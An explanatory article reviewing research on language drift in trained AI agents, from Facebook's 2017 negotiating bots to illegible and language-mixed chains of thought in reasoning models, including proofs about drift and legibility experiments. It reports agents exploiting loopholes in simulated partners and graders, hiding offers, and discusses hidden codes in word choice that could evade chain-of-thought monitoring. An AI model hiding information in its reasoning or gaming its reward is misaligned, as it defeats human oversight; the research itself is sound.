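A test result is strong evidence when it is much more likely under one explanation than the other. The next table illustrates this with invented probabilities, for someone who initially considers shorthand and malfunction equally likely.

| Result | Chance if shorthand | Chance if malfunction | New belief in shorthand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some conversations end in deals | 95% | 80% | 54% |
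| Messages vary with values | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| Messages don't vary with values | 5% | 40% | 11% |
| Swapped messages change the deals | 90% | 15% | 86% |
| Swapped messages leave deals unchanged | 10% | 85% | 11% |

The last column is the chance under shorthand divided by the sum of the two chances. The spokesperson's remark (first row) hardly changes the estimate, because a shared default would also produce deals. The probabilities are open to dispute, but any reasonable choice should give the swapping test more weight than the remark. The results are not independent, because a pair that reacts to swapped messages is more likely to react to a changed count too.

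Both readings can also be right about different parts of a message. If swapping the openings changed the deals but cutting the tails did not, Alice's first words would be a code and the repeated "to me"s a loop. The messages in Rita's experiment were like this, since only a few symbols carried information. The answer could also differ between the agents. Alice could understand Bob's "everything else" as an offer while Bob learned nothing from her lines.

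None of the published accounts of the 2017 run reports any of these tests. Because Facebook released its code and the human dialogues, other researchers could let both agents learn again and test the resulting language. They would need several runs, since training was sensitive to its settings, and even then the new agents might not have the same habits as Bob and Alice.

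## What have later experiments with negotiating agents found?

Other teams have run some of these tests on their own bargaining agents. Some of the agents began with no language, and others with fluent English.

### Bargaining with invented symbols

Working at DeepMind, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues built a game similar to Facebook's for agents that knew no words (*Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, 2018). Two agents divide up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each type of item is worth between 0 and 10 points to an agent, and neither can see the other's values. The agents take turns drawing up a proposed split. Either can end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal, and both score zero if they run out of turns. The researchers varied the limit between 4 and 10 turns, because with a fixed limit the agent that moved first could wait until the end and make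 a lopsided offer that its partner had to accept.

The agents had two channels. The proposal channel showed an agent the split its partner had proposed, and proposals were binding on whoever made them. The linguistic channel carried non-binding messages of up to six symbols from a set of 11, and the symbols had no meaning at the start. When only the linguistic channel was open, the proposals still decided who got what but stayed hidden, so an agent had to accept or refuse an offer it couldn't see.

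Cao and colleagues also varied the reward. Self-interested agents earned the value of their own items, as Facebook's did, while "prosocial" agents each earned the pair's combined total. The table shows the share of the best possible joint score that pairs achieved, with each range covering the middle half of the results.

| Open channels | Self-interested agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|
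| Proposals only | 81–95% | 89–100% |
| Cheap talk only | 61–94% | 100% |
| Both | 81–95% | 88–100% |
| Neither | 62–97% | 93–100% |

Cheap talk did not help the self-interested agents, which averaged 75% with it and 77% with no communication. Prosocial agents averaged 99% with cheap talk and 95% without it. They could do well without communicating because a simple strategy, such as one agent taking everything it values, already gives a good total.

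Self-interested agents mostly sent one symbol over and over, whatever the items were. To find out what the messages contained, the researchers trained a decoder to predict each agent's private values from the messages and the pile. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. For self-interested pairs, the decoder got 21% of one agent's values right and 25% of the other's. For prosocial pairs, it got only 26% right for the agent that moved first but 81% for its partner, so the partner had become the speaker and the first agent the listener.

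In one printed game, the pile held four peppers, five cherries and a strawberry. The strawberry was worth 9 points to the first agent and 10 to the second. The first agent sent the symbol 3 six times and, in its hidden proposal, claimed the cherries and the strawberry. The second replied "6, 6, 6, 4, 7, 4". The first then sent six 3s again but gave up the strawberry, which raised the joint total from 72 to 73, the maximum. A pair can therefore coordinate very well even when one agent repeats the same message and conveys almost nothing.

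These codes were also specific to each pair. In one experiment, five prosocial agents all learned with the same partner, but the correlations between the pairs' rankings of two-symbol combinations ranged from −0.23 to 0.27, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

One of Cao and colleagues' results fits poorly with their conclusion that language needs cooperation to emerge. When every game allowed the full ten turns, self-interested pairs achieved 23% of the best joint score without communication and 74% with cheap talk. Games with cheap talk also ended sooner, after an average of 4.3 turns instead of 7.9, so the messages may have affected when agents accepted offers even if they revealed nothing about values.

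### When silence pays

Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated the experiment three years later but, even with help from the original team, couldn't reproduce the result for self-interested agents with cheap talk. In the original, those agents had alternated at random between taking everything and getting nothing, which averaged out to an even split. In the new version, the agent that moved first took nearly everything, just as it did without communication.

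To check whether the agents had simply found it too hard to invent a code, the researchers replaced the symbols with a much easier system, in which an agent could show or hide the number in its proposal for each type of item. The agent that moved second showed its proposals, and the one that moved first hid everything. The first agent did better by hiding, since it dominated when the agents could not communicate and got only slightly more than half when both could see the proposals. Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that training had worked as it should and had taught the agent to communicate ineffectively.

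They then removed the advantage of silence. An agent could no longer accept an offer it hadn't seen, and the game ended only when one agent's proposal matched the other's last one. Both agents did equally badly without communication and better with cheap talk, although their scores with cheap talk were unstable and well below the maximum. Self-interested agents can therefore develop a useful code if both gain from it.

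Agents gain more from communicating when their interests overlap more. In one game where a receiver picks a point on a circle, agents that could send only a limited set of symbols communicated more when their targets were closer together. Once the targets were about 120 degrees apart, the messages were almost useless.

### What this implies for Bob and Alice

Facebook's agents had reasons to communicate even though they were self-interested, so Cao's results may not count against the shorthand reading. A deal in Facebook's game required both agents to record the same split, and an agent could not win by keeping its partner uninformed. The pair could also gain a lot by exchanging information. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) puts the highest possible average in that game at 7.5 points per agent, or 15 for the pair, compared with 10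 for a default split.

The two agents still had reasons to hide information from each other. An agent benefits if its partner knows which items it insists on, but may lose by revealing how much those items are worth to it. If Bob and Alice had a working code, they would more likely have used it to state demands than to reveal their true values, and "everything else" could be such a demand. If they had settled on a default split that favoured one of them, that agent could also have benefited from staying silent rather than reopening the question.

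Alice's nearly constant messages resemble the uninformative repeated symbols sent by Cao's self-interested agents. They also resemble the prosocial listener's six 3s, and that listener's partner was sending useful messages. The repetition therefore doesn't show which kind of pair Bob and Alice were. Bob and Alice also didn't have to invent a code from nothing, since both began with English words that already had a shared meaning.

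### Repetition in good English

Two teams went back to Facebook's game and its human dialogues. One of them, He and colleagues, used Facebook's program for its word-by-word agents, keeping the practice partner frozen but leaving out the regular returns to imitation. The team compared these agents with its own, which chose types of move instead of words. Mechanical Turk workers then bargained with the agents and rated from 1 to 5 how much their partner had behaved like a reasonable human. In the table, the agent's average score in the game comes first and the person's second.

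| Agent | Human-likeness | Scores | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.6 | 5.5 to 5.3 | 78% |
| Words, imitation only | 3.8 | 4.7 to 5.0 | 70% |
| Words, rewarded for its own score | 1.7 | 2.9 to 1.8 | 33% |
| Words, rewarded for equal scores | 3.2 | 5.7 to 5.9 | 79% |
| Moves, imitation only | 3.2 | 5.2 to 5.0 | 67% |
| Moves, rewarded for its own score | 2.8 | 3.3 to 2.3 | 38% |

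The word-by-word agent that was rewarded for its own score picked an offer and repeated a sentence such as "i need the ball." until the conversation ended. It didn't produce anything like Alice's lines. In a second task, haggling over used goods from Craigslist, the three most common sentences made up 81.6% of the messages from the agent with this kind of reward. By contrast, an agent that earned more when the two scores were equal made reasonable offers, reached deals quickly and sounded fairly natural.

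Facebook's agent, which did return to imitation during training, reached deals with people about twice as often as He's word-by-word agent with a similar reward. The comparison is rough because the people and some settings differed, but it suggests that returning to imitation helped with more than grammar.

Separating the choice of moves from their wording made the agent sound more human, but people were hardly more willing to deal with it, and most of its bad bargaining remained. Like Facebook's agent, it refused to compromise because its simulated partner usually gave in after a few rounds of insistence.

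Zhao and colleagues kept both of Facebook's safeguards and ran one imitation update after every four reinforcement learning updates. They compared an agent that worked word by word with one that learned to choose abstract actions. The scores in the next table come from negotiations with a simulated partner, and the last column shows the number of different messages each agent used across 200 test scenarios.

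| Agent | Perplexity | Score | Deals reached | Different messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, imitation only | 5.23 | 3.75 | 59% | 109 |
| Words, with reinforcement learning | 8.23 | 7.61 | 86% | 5 |
| Actions, imitation only | 5.35 | 2.65 | 41% | 58 |
| Actions, with reinforcement learning | 6.14 | 7.27 | 87% | 202 |

The word-by-word agent doubled its score with five messages. In one dialogue, it wrote "I need the hat and ball" three times. The partner objected twice and then agreed, and the agent scored 10 points to the partner's 4. Zhao and colleagues call this a loophole in the simulated partner.

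The agent's perplexity on human-written text rose sharply, although the sentences in its printed dialogues were good English. A model that nearly always writes one of five sentences gives a low probability to everything else people wrote, so higher perplexity can result from repetitive writing as well as broken grammar.

Zhao and colleagues did get broken English from a different task, in which the agent gave travel information. Reinforcement learning on words, without any imitation, raised the success rate from 61% to 79%, but it also raised perplexity from 3.98 to 17.11. One reply about trains was mostly placeholders for train numbers and days, repeated several times. A script judged success by whether the replies contained the requested information, and the rest of each conversation came from a recording, so no partner had to understand the replies. Repetition that looks like Alice's can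 therefore earn a reward without being a code. The agent that chose abstract actions also reached 79%, with a perplexity of only 5.22.

### Self-play with a large language model

All of these agents were small networks that had learned their language for one task. Liao and colleagues instead used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that had already read a vast amount of human text, to play Facebook's game. Two copies played 500 games, and the researchers trained the model to imitate the dialogues with above-average scores. They repeated this cycle up to ten times. Both sides changed together, as in the run in which the agents stopped using normal English, and the main experiments used no human dialogues about books, hats and balls.

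This method is somewhat similar to Facebook's but simpler. It replaces the factor r − μ in the earlier formula with 1 for an above-average dialogue and 0 for any other, and it does not reward good English.

The model nevertheless kept to English as it improved. With the original reward, its average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 against itself and from 0.8 to 4.9 against people. Before training, it invented items, broke the rules and reached a deal with itself in only 6.8% of games. After training, it reached a deal in 96.4% of games with itself and 76.5% of games with people. The gain came almost entirely from completing more games. Later versions showed no sign of scoring higher in games with people that ended in a deal.

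Liao and colleagues found that dialogues became shorter and used fewer different words. When each agent earned the pair's combined total, the dialogues grew longer instead, and the agents often told each other exactly what their items were worth. GPT-4, a stronger model, checked for messages that misstated values, proposed impossible splits or contradicted an earlier agreement. The share of such messages fell from 27% to 6% with the original reward. Meaning therefore became more reliable, whereas it had decayed in the translation and picture games.

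The exception came when the researchers made the game strictly competitive, so that each agent earned its own score minus its partner's. When recording the deal, the model learned to submit the items its partner should take instead of its own. Suppose two agents agree that one gets two of three balls and the other gets one. If both reverse their submissions, the numbers still add up to three and the deal is valid, but if only one does, they don't add up and both agents score zero. The model reached agreement with itself more and more often, but early trials with people failed about 95% of the time.

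This closely resembles the swap of "hat" and "ball" described earlier, except that it happened in the formal submission and did not affect the English conversation. Few strictly competitive games produced a valid deal, so Liao and colleagues think training made the model repeat an accident from the few that did.

They offer two main explanations for the lack of drift in the other games. Ten rounds may have been too few, or a model that has learned from many people's writing may resist drift better. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and its training method may also have helped prevent drift.

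### Negotiators trained since 2025

More recent projects apply reinforcement learning directly to language models, and the negotiators in their published examples generally write readable English. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that progressed from naive bargaining to verbal persuasion in four phases.

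Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) give the most detailed account of the agents' wording in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*. They trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers, who negotiated contracts with 7 to 10 terms against frozen OpenAI models as buyers. The reward was the value of the deal to the seller, minus small deductions for badly formatted turns and long negotiations. A KL penalty kept each seller close to the original model. In a typical exchange about a car, the seller accepts $40,000 if the buyer adds a service plan and accessories.

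When the researchers made the training updates ten times larger, the smallest model's average score rose from 0.422 to 0.473, on a scale from −0.3 to 1, but 91.6% of its messages now contained a stray bracket. More than half began with "I appreciate", compared with 16.1% before training. The gain appeared only against a new buyer from OpenAI, whose models the smallest model had practised with. Its score did not detectably improve against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

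A model could also drift while its text stayed fluent. In a used-car sale that was not part of training, one version of the largest model opened as if it were the buyer in 78.1% of negotiations, yet its score was no lower. That model had moved further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, than the one with the stray brackets, so KL divergence was a poor guide to which text looked broken.

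These sellers state their terms both in prose and in a separate structured field, and the buyer sees a running list of the terms. The list works much like Cao's proposal channel, so the agents have little need to invent a code for their offers. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a similar arrangement for dividing books, hats and balls. A model writes each proposed split in a marked box, and its partner must explicitly accept.

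Most of these projects also train only one side. The partner in *Iterative Policy Optimization* never changes, and *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) uses a fixed GPT-4.1 as the partner. In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), the partner is a frozen copy of the model at the current stage of training. Because that copy changes as training goes on, the two could in principle drift away from normal English together.

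*Training an Expert Negotiator* (Kolluri and Zhu, 2025), a Stanford course project, came closer to Facebook's run by rewarding both sides. Two copies of a small Qwen model (1.5 billion parameters) divided three resources. After 500 games, only 25% of their latest games followed the required format, and some of the output was nonsense such as Python code. A model that first imitated GPT-4o-mini, then trained against it while repeatedly returning to imitation, followed the format in all of its last 20 games and won 65% of them. Without the initial imitation, 5% of games followed the format.

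The remedy resembles Facebook's, but the problem may be different because the small model had never mastered the format. Its failures aren't evidence that it drifted away from a language it could already use. The results also varied a great deal between runs.

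## Does the same drift appear in today's language models?

In most reinforcement learning on language models today, the model works alone, without a bargaining partner. It gets a mathematics or programming problem, writes out its reasoning (its chain of thought) and gives an answer, which a program checks. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. As in Facebook's game, the score depends on the outcome, not on the wording used to reach it. Several models trained this way have produced reasoning that mixes languages, uses ordinary words in unexplained ways or stops making sense to people.

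### Rewarding only the answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The team started with a model that had learned from a large body of text and trained it by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The reward had two equal parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. The researchers deliberately put no constraints on the content of the reasoning. The model's accuracy on problems from a high-school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

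The model made 16 attempts at each question. If attempt i earned reward rᵢ, its weight in training was

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

This closely resembles the r − μ in Facebook's method. If four of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The weight applies to the whole attempt, so a stray Chinese word in a correct English solution gets the same weight as the step that solved the problem.

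The training did include a penalty, based on KL divergence, for moving away from a reference model. But the penalty had a weight of only 0.001, and every 400 steps the researchers replaced the reference with the latest version of the model. Over 10,400 steps, the model could gradually move far from its original behavior.

The comparison with Bob and Alice is limited. Bob's words had to get Alice to record a matching deal, whereas the main reader of a chain of thought is the model that wrote it, which has no rival to mislead. A model may also develop a private usage more easily than two bargaining agents, because it writes and reads with the same parameters, while they have to change together.

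Writing can also help a model regardless of what the words mean. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so a longer text gives it more computation before it answers, and later steps can use the results of that computation as well as the words. Even meaningless words in a chain of thought might therefore help the model, whereas words that gave Alice no information would have been padding.

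### English and Chinese in one chain of thought

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes combined English and Chinese, the two main languages in its original training. For the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, the team first had the model imitate thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. They also added a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words.

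For a question in English, a chain of thought with 180 English words out of 200 would score 0.9. This measure detects a change of language and little else. Alice's "balls have zero to me to me" would score 1 because every word is English.

DeepSeek's researchers tested the extra reward on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's data. The reward kept the model's language consistent during reinforcement learning, whereas without it the model mixed languages more and more. Accuracy in mathematics was about the same either way, but accuracy in programming was slightly lower with the reward. Later papers often cite this result as proof that readability reduces performance, but it comes from one small model and shows no clear loss in mathematics.

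Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, found a larger loss. Forcing a model to reason in a single language lowered its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, by 5.6 percentage points. They identified reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the training stage that brings on the mixing. The loss may be larger because they restricted the model after it had already learned to mix, whereas DeepSeek's small model could adapt to its reward during training.

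Li and colleagues also trained a small program to predict whether a given language switch would help or hurt. Steering the model with these predictions raised accuracy by 2.92 points, so the model's own choices about when to switch were useful overall but could be improved.

The benefit can disappear with other languages. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 still mixes languages despite the reward. Restricting its reasoning to Latin or Chinese characters improved results on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) describes reasoning reverting to a model's dominant language during reinforcement learning, with severe losses in languages that have little training data. Both results suggest that models drift towards the language they handle best, which isn't always the best one for the task.

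This gives some support to the shorthand reading, since non-standard wording can help a model reach the answer. It only weakly supports the idea of an invented code, because anyone who knows English and Chinese can read the result. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores each chain of thought separately for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether it contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. A chain in a foreign language can score badly on legibility but perfectly on coverage. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, doubt that language mixing counts as drift, since bilingual people also mix languages.

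### Strange words in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's models have produced stranger text. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, the evaluation organisation METR printed a passage of reasoning that included "But forging above", "Ear illusions" and stray quotation marks in place of words. The passage then moves on to "Now final code steps" without comment. METR said this happened occasionally, and other excerpts in the same report are clipped but readable.

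One of the more readable excerpts contains the instruction "ensure marinade", followed by a note about calling a particular OpenAI model. METR's evaluators saw "marinade" many times and couldn't establish what it meant. When one user asked GPT-5 about the word in a new conversation, it replied that "marinade" was its shorthand for a hard requirement. Someone else asked a similar question several times and got a range of unrelated answers. Much like Kahn's translation of Bob, GPT-5's explanation fits the sentence, but nobody has tested whether the word has that effect.

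*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible causes of such text. One is that the model develops a new language that helps it think more efficiently. This might begin with small shifts, as when OpenAI's o3, an earlier reasoning model, wrote "watchers" for people who might read its reasoning. Another is that training reinforces a slip in wording that happens to occur in successful attempts, much as an athlete keeps wearing the socks from a winning match. 1a3orn calls these habits spandrels, a term from evolutionary biology for by-products that serve no purpose of their own.

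Meta's researchers saw something like this when they trained a programming model, according to a passage from their paper that a reader quoted under 1a3orn's post. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer at first, but it could increase later if some attempts containing it succeeded and training reinforced them.

1a3orn also suggests that odd text may help a model stop repeating a line of reasoning, by putting distance between the model and that reasoning. In one excerpt, o3 repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, wrote "Ok I'm going insane" and then went back to ordinary reasoning. If the repetition helped, it was neither a plain malfunction nor a shorthand, because it was useful without conveying anything.

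Under the same post, another reader noted that GPT-5's reasoning in METR's report contains blocks of full stops, nearly all exactly 16 long. METR had cut some of these blocks, so the count is incomplete. Like Bob's full stops, blocks whose length barely varies can hardly carry a message. Language models often store a common run of punctuation as a single token, so GPT-5 may have produced all 16 full stops in one step.

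Readable text could also carry hidden information. One commenter pointed out that choosing among eight near-synonyms, such as "firm plan" and "robust plan", could convey three bits of information unrelated to the words' meanings. 1a3orn replied that these words already differ in meaning, so there is little reason for a second code to develop on top of them. The evidence that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens patterns already in a model also counts against the idea.

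### What happens without the odd passages

1a3orn proposes testing the odd words by removing them. If they are a working language, the model should do much worse, and if they are accidental, it should do about as well as before. Jose's *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind. According to Sullivan and Koller's summary, Jose found that leading reasoning models sometimes write nonsensical passages within otherwise valid reasoning, and that removing these passages lowers performance considerably.

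This is the best evidence that the strange text is useful, but it doesn't show that the text means anything. Jose, commenting as Jozdien on 1a3orn's post shortly before his paper came out, favoured a version of the accident theory. He thought the odd tokens probably weren't part of the reasoning but had become useful anyway, perhaps because each one triggers another round of computation, so he expected removing them to do some harm, "though not much". He also warned that a model may do worse because the edited text is unfamiliar, the same objection Lowe and colleagues raised to deleting an agent's messages.

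As with Alice's messages, replacing the strange passages would be more informative than deleting them. Researchers could swap each one for a passage of the same length from the model's reasoning on another problem, which would keep the extra computation but remove any content specific to the original problem. If accuracy still fell, the content probably mattered.

At least some language models can use a shorthand that people can't read. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2026 paper by Zhu and colleagues, who prompted models to compress passages into a form illegible to people and found that models reading the result lost little. But those models were told to compress, whereas training that rewards correct answers includes no such instruction.

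It is also unclear whether better models write less legible reasoning. For *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models and gave progressively longer portions to two small models, which tried to finish the problems. The more accurate of the 12 models tended to write reasoning that helped the small models less (a correlation of −0.39, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation). The most accurate, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh for helpfulness, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was third for accuracy and first for helpfulness. Reasoning may also score low because it skips steps a weaker model needs, even if it is written in perfect English.

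### Drift as a KL divergence

Sullivan and Koller, of Saarland University in Germany, set out to prove when drift can happen. They treat a language model π as a probability distribution over pairs, each consisting of a chain of thought z and an answer y, given a question x. A second distribution, P, describes what people would write. The model's language drift is

LD(π) = E[ Σ P(z, y | x) × ln( P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) ) ],

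where the sum runs over all possible pairs and E averages over questions. The sum is the KL divergence of the model from human language. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows when the model gives a very low probability to something people would write. Suppose people write a certain solution 10% of the time. If the model writes it 0.1% of the time, that solution adds 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46. There is no upper limit, because the model's probability can get as close to zero as it likes.

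Nobody can calculate P in practice, but the proofs require only a few assumptions about it, mainly that people have at least a tiny chance of writing any possible text and any possible answer.

The first theorem covers reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Sullivan and Koller represent a training run as a series of versions of the model whose average reward never falls. They prove that drift in such runs has no upper limit:

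sup LD(πₙ) = ∞,

where πₙ is the last version and "sup" means the least upper bound over all possible runs.

The proof uses an extreme model that always writes the reasoning people would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. This model is blended with the original, which gets a share of 1/(n + 1). At n = 9, the blend behaves like the original 10% of the time and like the extreme model the other 90%. As n grows, the average reward never drops below its starting point, while the probability of all other reasoning shrinks towards zero and drift grows without limit.

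The extreme model doesn't use its reasoning, since it gives the right answer no matter what reasoning it writes. The theorem is therefore as consistent with useless noise as with a shorthand. It also shows only that such a run is possible. Sullivan and Koller say that reinforcement learning permits drift but doesn't by itself cause it.

Their second theorem covers supervised learning on examples that include both reasoning and answers. For any starting model and any source of examples that meets the assumptions, there is a finite number γ such that

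sup LD(πₙ) ≤ γ.

Imitation limits drift because it penalizes a model for giving a very low probability to any text its examples might contain. Since every possible text has some chance of appearing, the model can't rule out human wording. The limit on drift could still be very large, and a particular imitation run could drift further than a particular reinforcement learning run. The theorem is consistent with the practice of returning to imitation in small dialogue models, though it covers only imitation, not a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning.

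### Must readable reasoning cost performance?

The third theorem is the most striking and the easiest to misread. It states that for every drift limit ε there is a looser limit δ, with δ > ε, such that

best reward with LD ≤ δ > best reward with LD ≤ ε.

A model that is allowed to drift further can always score higher. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't limit drift without limiting performance, and will have to accept more drift to keep improving their most capable models.

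But the definition of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning. The standard rule for splitting a KL divergence gives, for each question,

total drift = drift in the reasoning + average drift in the answers that follow it.

Suppose a model's reasoning has the same distribution as people's, so the first term is zero. After this reasoning, people give the right answer 80% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time. The table shows what happens as the model becomes more certain of the right answer.

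| Model's chance of the right answer | Drift in the reasoning | Total drift |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.04 |
| 99% | 0 | 0.43 |
| 99.9% | 0 | 0.88 |
| 99.9999% | 0 | 2.26 |

Total drift goes to infinity as the model approaches a perfect score, even though its reasoning has not changed. The theorem holds because people sometimes give wrong answers and an ideal model never does. If the limit applied only to the reasoning, a model could in principle reach the highest possible reward with no drift.

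Sullivan and Koller concede that the answers alone can produce the drift in their theorem, but they think this still counts as drift. They imagine a problem so hard that people's reasoning about it usually leads to a wrong answer. They argue that if a model wrote the same faulty reasoning and then gave the right answer, its words must have changed meaning.

That would be a worrying kind of drift, like the flawless English captions to which Lazaridou's agents gave their own meanings. But the model could also write correct reasoning that is easy to follow even though people rarely come up with it, such as a short new proof in plain English. Their definition would count this as large drift too, because it depends on how likely people are to write a text, not on whether they can read it.

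The theorem also doesn't give the size of the loss. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they haven't established it and that none of their experiments tests the theorem. In the table, loosening the limit from 0.43 to 0.88 raises accuracy by less than one percentage point. They suggest that the theorem may explain why DeepSeek's language reward lowered performance, but that loss was slight and limited to programming. In the earlier translation game, the jointly trained agents whose English drifted least had the highest scores. The proof therefore doesn't show that keeping reasoning readable substantially lowers performance, though it may for some tasks.

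### Three small models and their readers

The experiments examine when drift occurs. Sullivan and Koller suspected that it comes from learning something new. If a model can already solve a problem, reinforcement learning only has to make its existing good behaviour more frequent, and its language can stay the same. If it has to discover a new way of solving the problem, it may also pick up new ways of writing by accident.

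The study used three small models: Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with about 1 billion parameters each, and Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion. The task was GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with worked solutions. Each model was trained five times by reinforcement learning and five times by supervised learning, with a different random seed each time, making 30 runs in all.

Since they couldn't measure drift directly, they measured how well other models could follow the reasoning. They cut each chain of thought at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and asked three other small models to guess the final answer without seeing the question. A guess counted as a success if it matched the original model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Roytburg and colleagues used a similar method but scored their models on correct answers.

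The table gives the average accuracy for each type of training. The last column gives the difference in legibility between the two types, measured as the area under a curve, first for the best version from each run and then for versions with similar accuracy. A negative number means reinforcement learning produced the less legible reasoning.

| Model | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Supervised learning | Legibility difference |
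|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24, −0.28 |
| Gemma | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17, −0.18 |
| Qwen | 20% | 79% | 63% | 0.02, 0.01 |

Qwen was different because it could already do much of the task. Before training, all three models tended to answer the question, then invent more questions and answer those too. The scoring program counted only the last answer, so Qwen scored 20%. In another 41% of cases, its first answer was correct but it failed to stop there. About two-thirds of its gain from reinforcement learning could therefore come from learning to stop. Counting first answers, Llama began at 8% and Gemma at 3%, so they had much more to learn.

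This pattern fits the hypothesis, but the evidence is only that one model behaved differently from two others. Qwen was also larger, far more accurate and trained on different text, and any of these differences might have kept its reasoning legible. Training Qwen on a task that was new to it would be a better test.

The legibility measure also has problems. The supervised models imitated GSM8K's human solutions, and the readers may have seen many solutions in that style during training, which may have made the style easier for them to predict. Reasoning that puts the decisive calculation near the end will also score worse at most of the cut-off points, even if the English is clear.

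The printed examples are far less strange than "Ear illusions". In one, John adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer who charges $100 and offers a 30% discount. The Llama model trained by reinforcement learning writes that "the cost of the dog is $100" and reaches the right answer of $70. Sullivan and Koller read this as a change in meaning, with "the cost of the dog" standing for the price of the grooming. In another example, the model writes "2 - 25 = 23" where it should have subtracted 2 from 25. These could be early signs of semantic drift, or just the mistakes of a small model that gets most problems wrong. Models trained by supervised learning also wrote some odd sums, including "15 - 15 = 5" from Gemma.

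A model can take faulty steps to a correct answer without having developed a private language. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examines a model trained only on clean worked solutions to arithmetic problems, where a program can check every step. Of the model's correct answers, 0.5% followed invalid reasoning on problems with 15 operations, and 31.6% did on problems with 23. Training on worked solutions still made the model much more accurate on problems harder than those it had practised on, so a chain of thought can be useful without being valid.

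Sullivan and Koller tested whether their models were using the reasoning they wrote. They replaced each chain of thought with one of similar length that the same model had written for a different question, then measured how likely the model was to give its original answer. This is equivalent to swapping Alice's messages to see whether Bob reacts. The probability fell in all the runs, by an average of 0.69 in one of the Llama runs with reinforcement learning, which rules out the idea that the reasoning had no effect on the answers. But a solution to another question contains the wrong numbers as well as different wording, so the test can't show whether the unusual phrases contributed to the drop.

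### Do separate runs drift the same way?

If one way of writing were best for solving problems, separate training runs should arrive at something similar. To test this, Sullivan and Koller replaced the outside readers with the other four runs of the same model and training method. The Llama runs with reinforcement learning were worse at interpreting one another's writing than the supervised Llama runs were, with a difference of −0.17 for the best versions and −0.15 at similar accuracy. The differences for Gemma were −0.09 and −0.14. Qwen showed the opposite pattern, with differences of 0.56 and 0.39.

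They conclude that Llama and Gemma drifted in a different direction in each run. This is plausible, and it matches the bargaining agents of Cao and colleagues, whose codes differed from one pair to the next. But the supervised runs were bound to resemble one another because they all imitated the same human solutions. The reinforcement learning runs were also harder for outsiders to read, and the lower scores might reflect that general difficulty rather than different directions of drift. Testing each run on its own reasoning would help to separate these explanations. If a run could read its own reasoning much better than the other runs could, it would have developed a private form of language.

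In an informal comparison of OpenAI's models, "marinade", "illusions" and "overshadow" turn up in the reasoning of both o3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 may have inherited the words, through shared training data or by building on the earlier model, which is a simpler explanation than both models discovering the same useful vocabulary. Jose also found illegible reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 and xAI's Grok 4, but a forum reader who looked through reasoning from DeepSeek and Qwen models didn't find the peculiar phrasing of OpenAI's models. The choice of words seems to depend more on a model's training history than on the problems it solves. That fits an accidental habit, but it would also fit a codebook, in which any word will do as long as the model that writes it can use it later.

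## Is drift from readable language dangerous?

Drift from readable language can be dangerous because people lose a way of checking an AI system when they can't follow what it writes, whatever caused the drift. The loss of that check is a serious problem, though strange wording is only one part of it. Nothing known about Facebook's 2017 experiment supports the belief, held by some readers at the time, that its bots were plotting. Odd wording is also poor evidence that a system has something to hide, though some people take any departure from normal English as a sign of this.

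### The alarm of 2017

By the start of August 2017, the coverage had become lurid. In examples collected by The Register, The Sun asked "Are machines taking over?" and Australia's Seven News spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency". Snopes thinks it was probably no coincidence that the story took off in the same month as Musk's speech to the state governors. Musk urged them to regulate AI before it was too late, and said that once people were aware of the risk they would be "extremely afraid, as they should be". The remarks Snopes quotes are about AI in general and don't mention chatbots.

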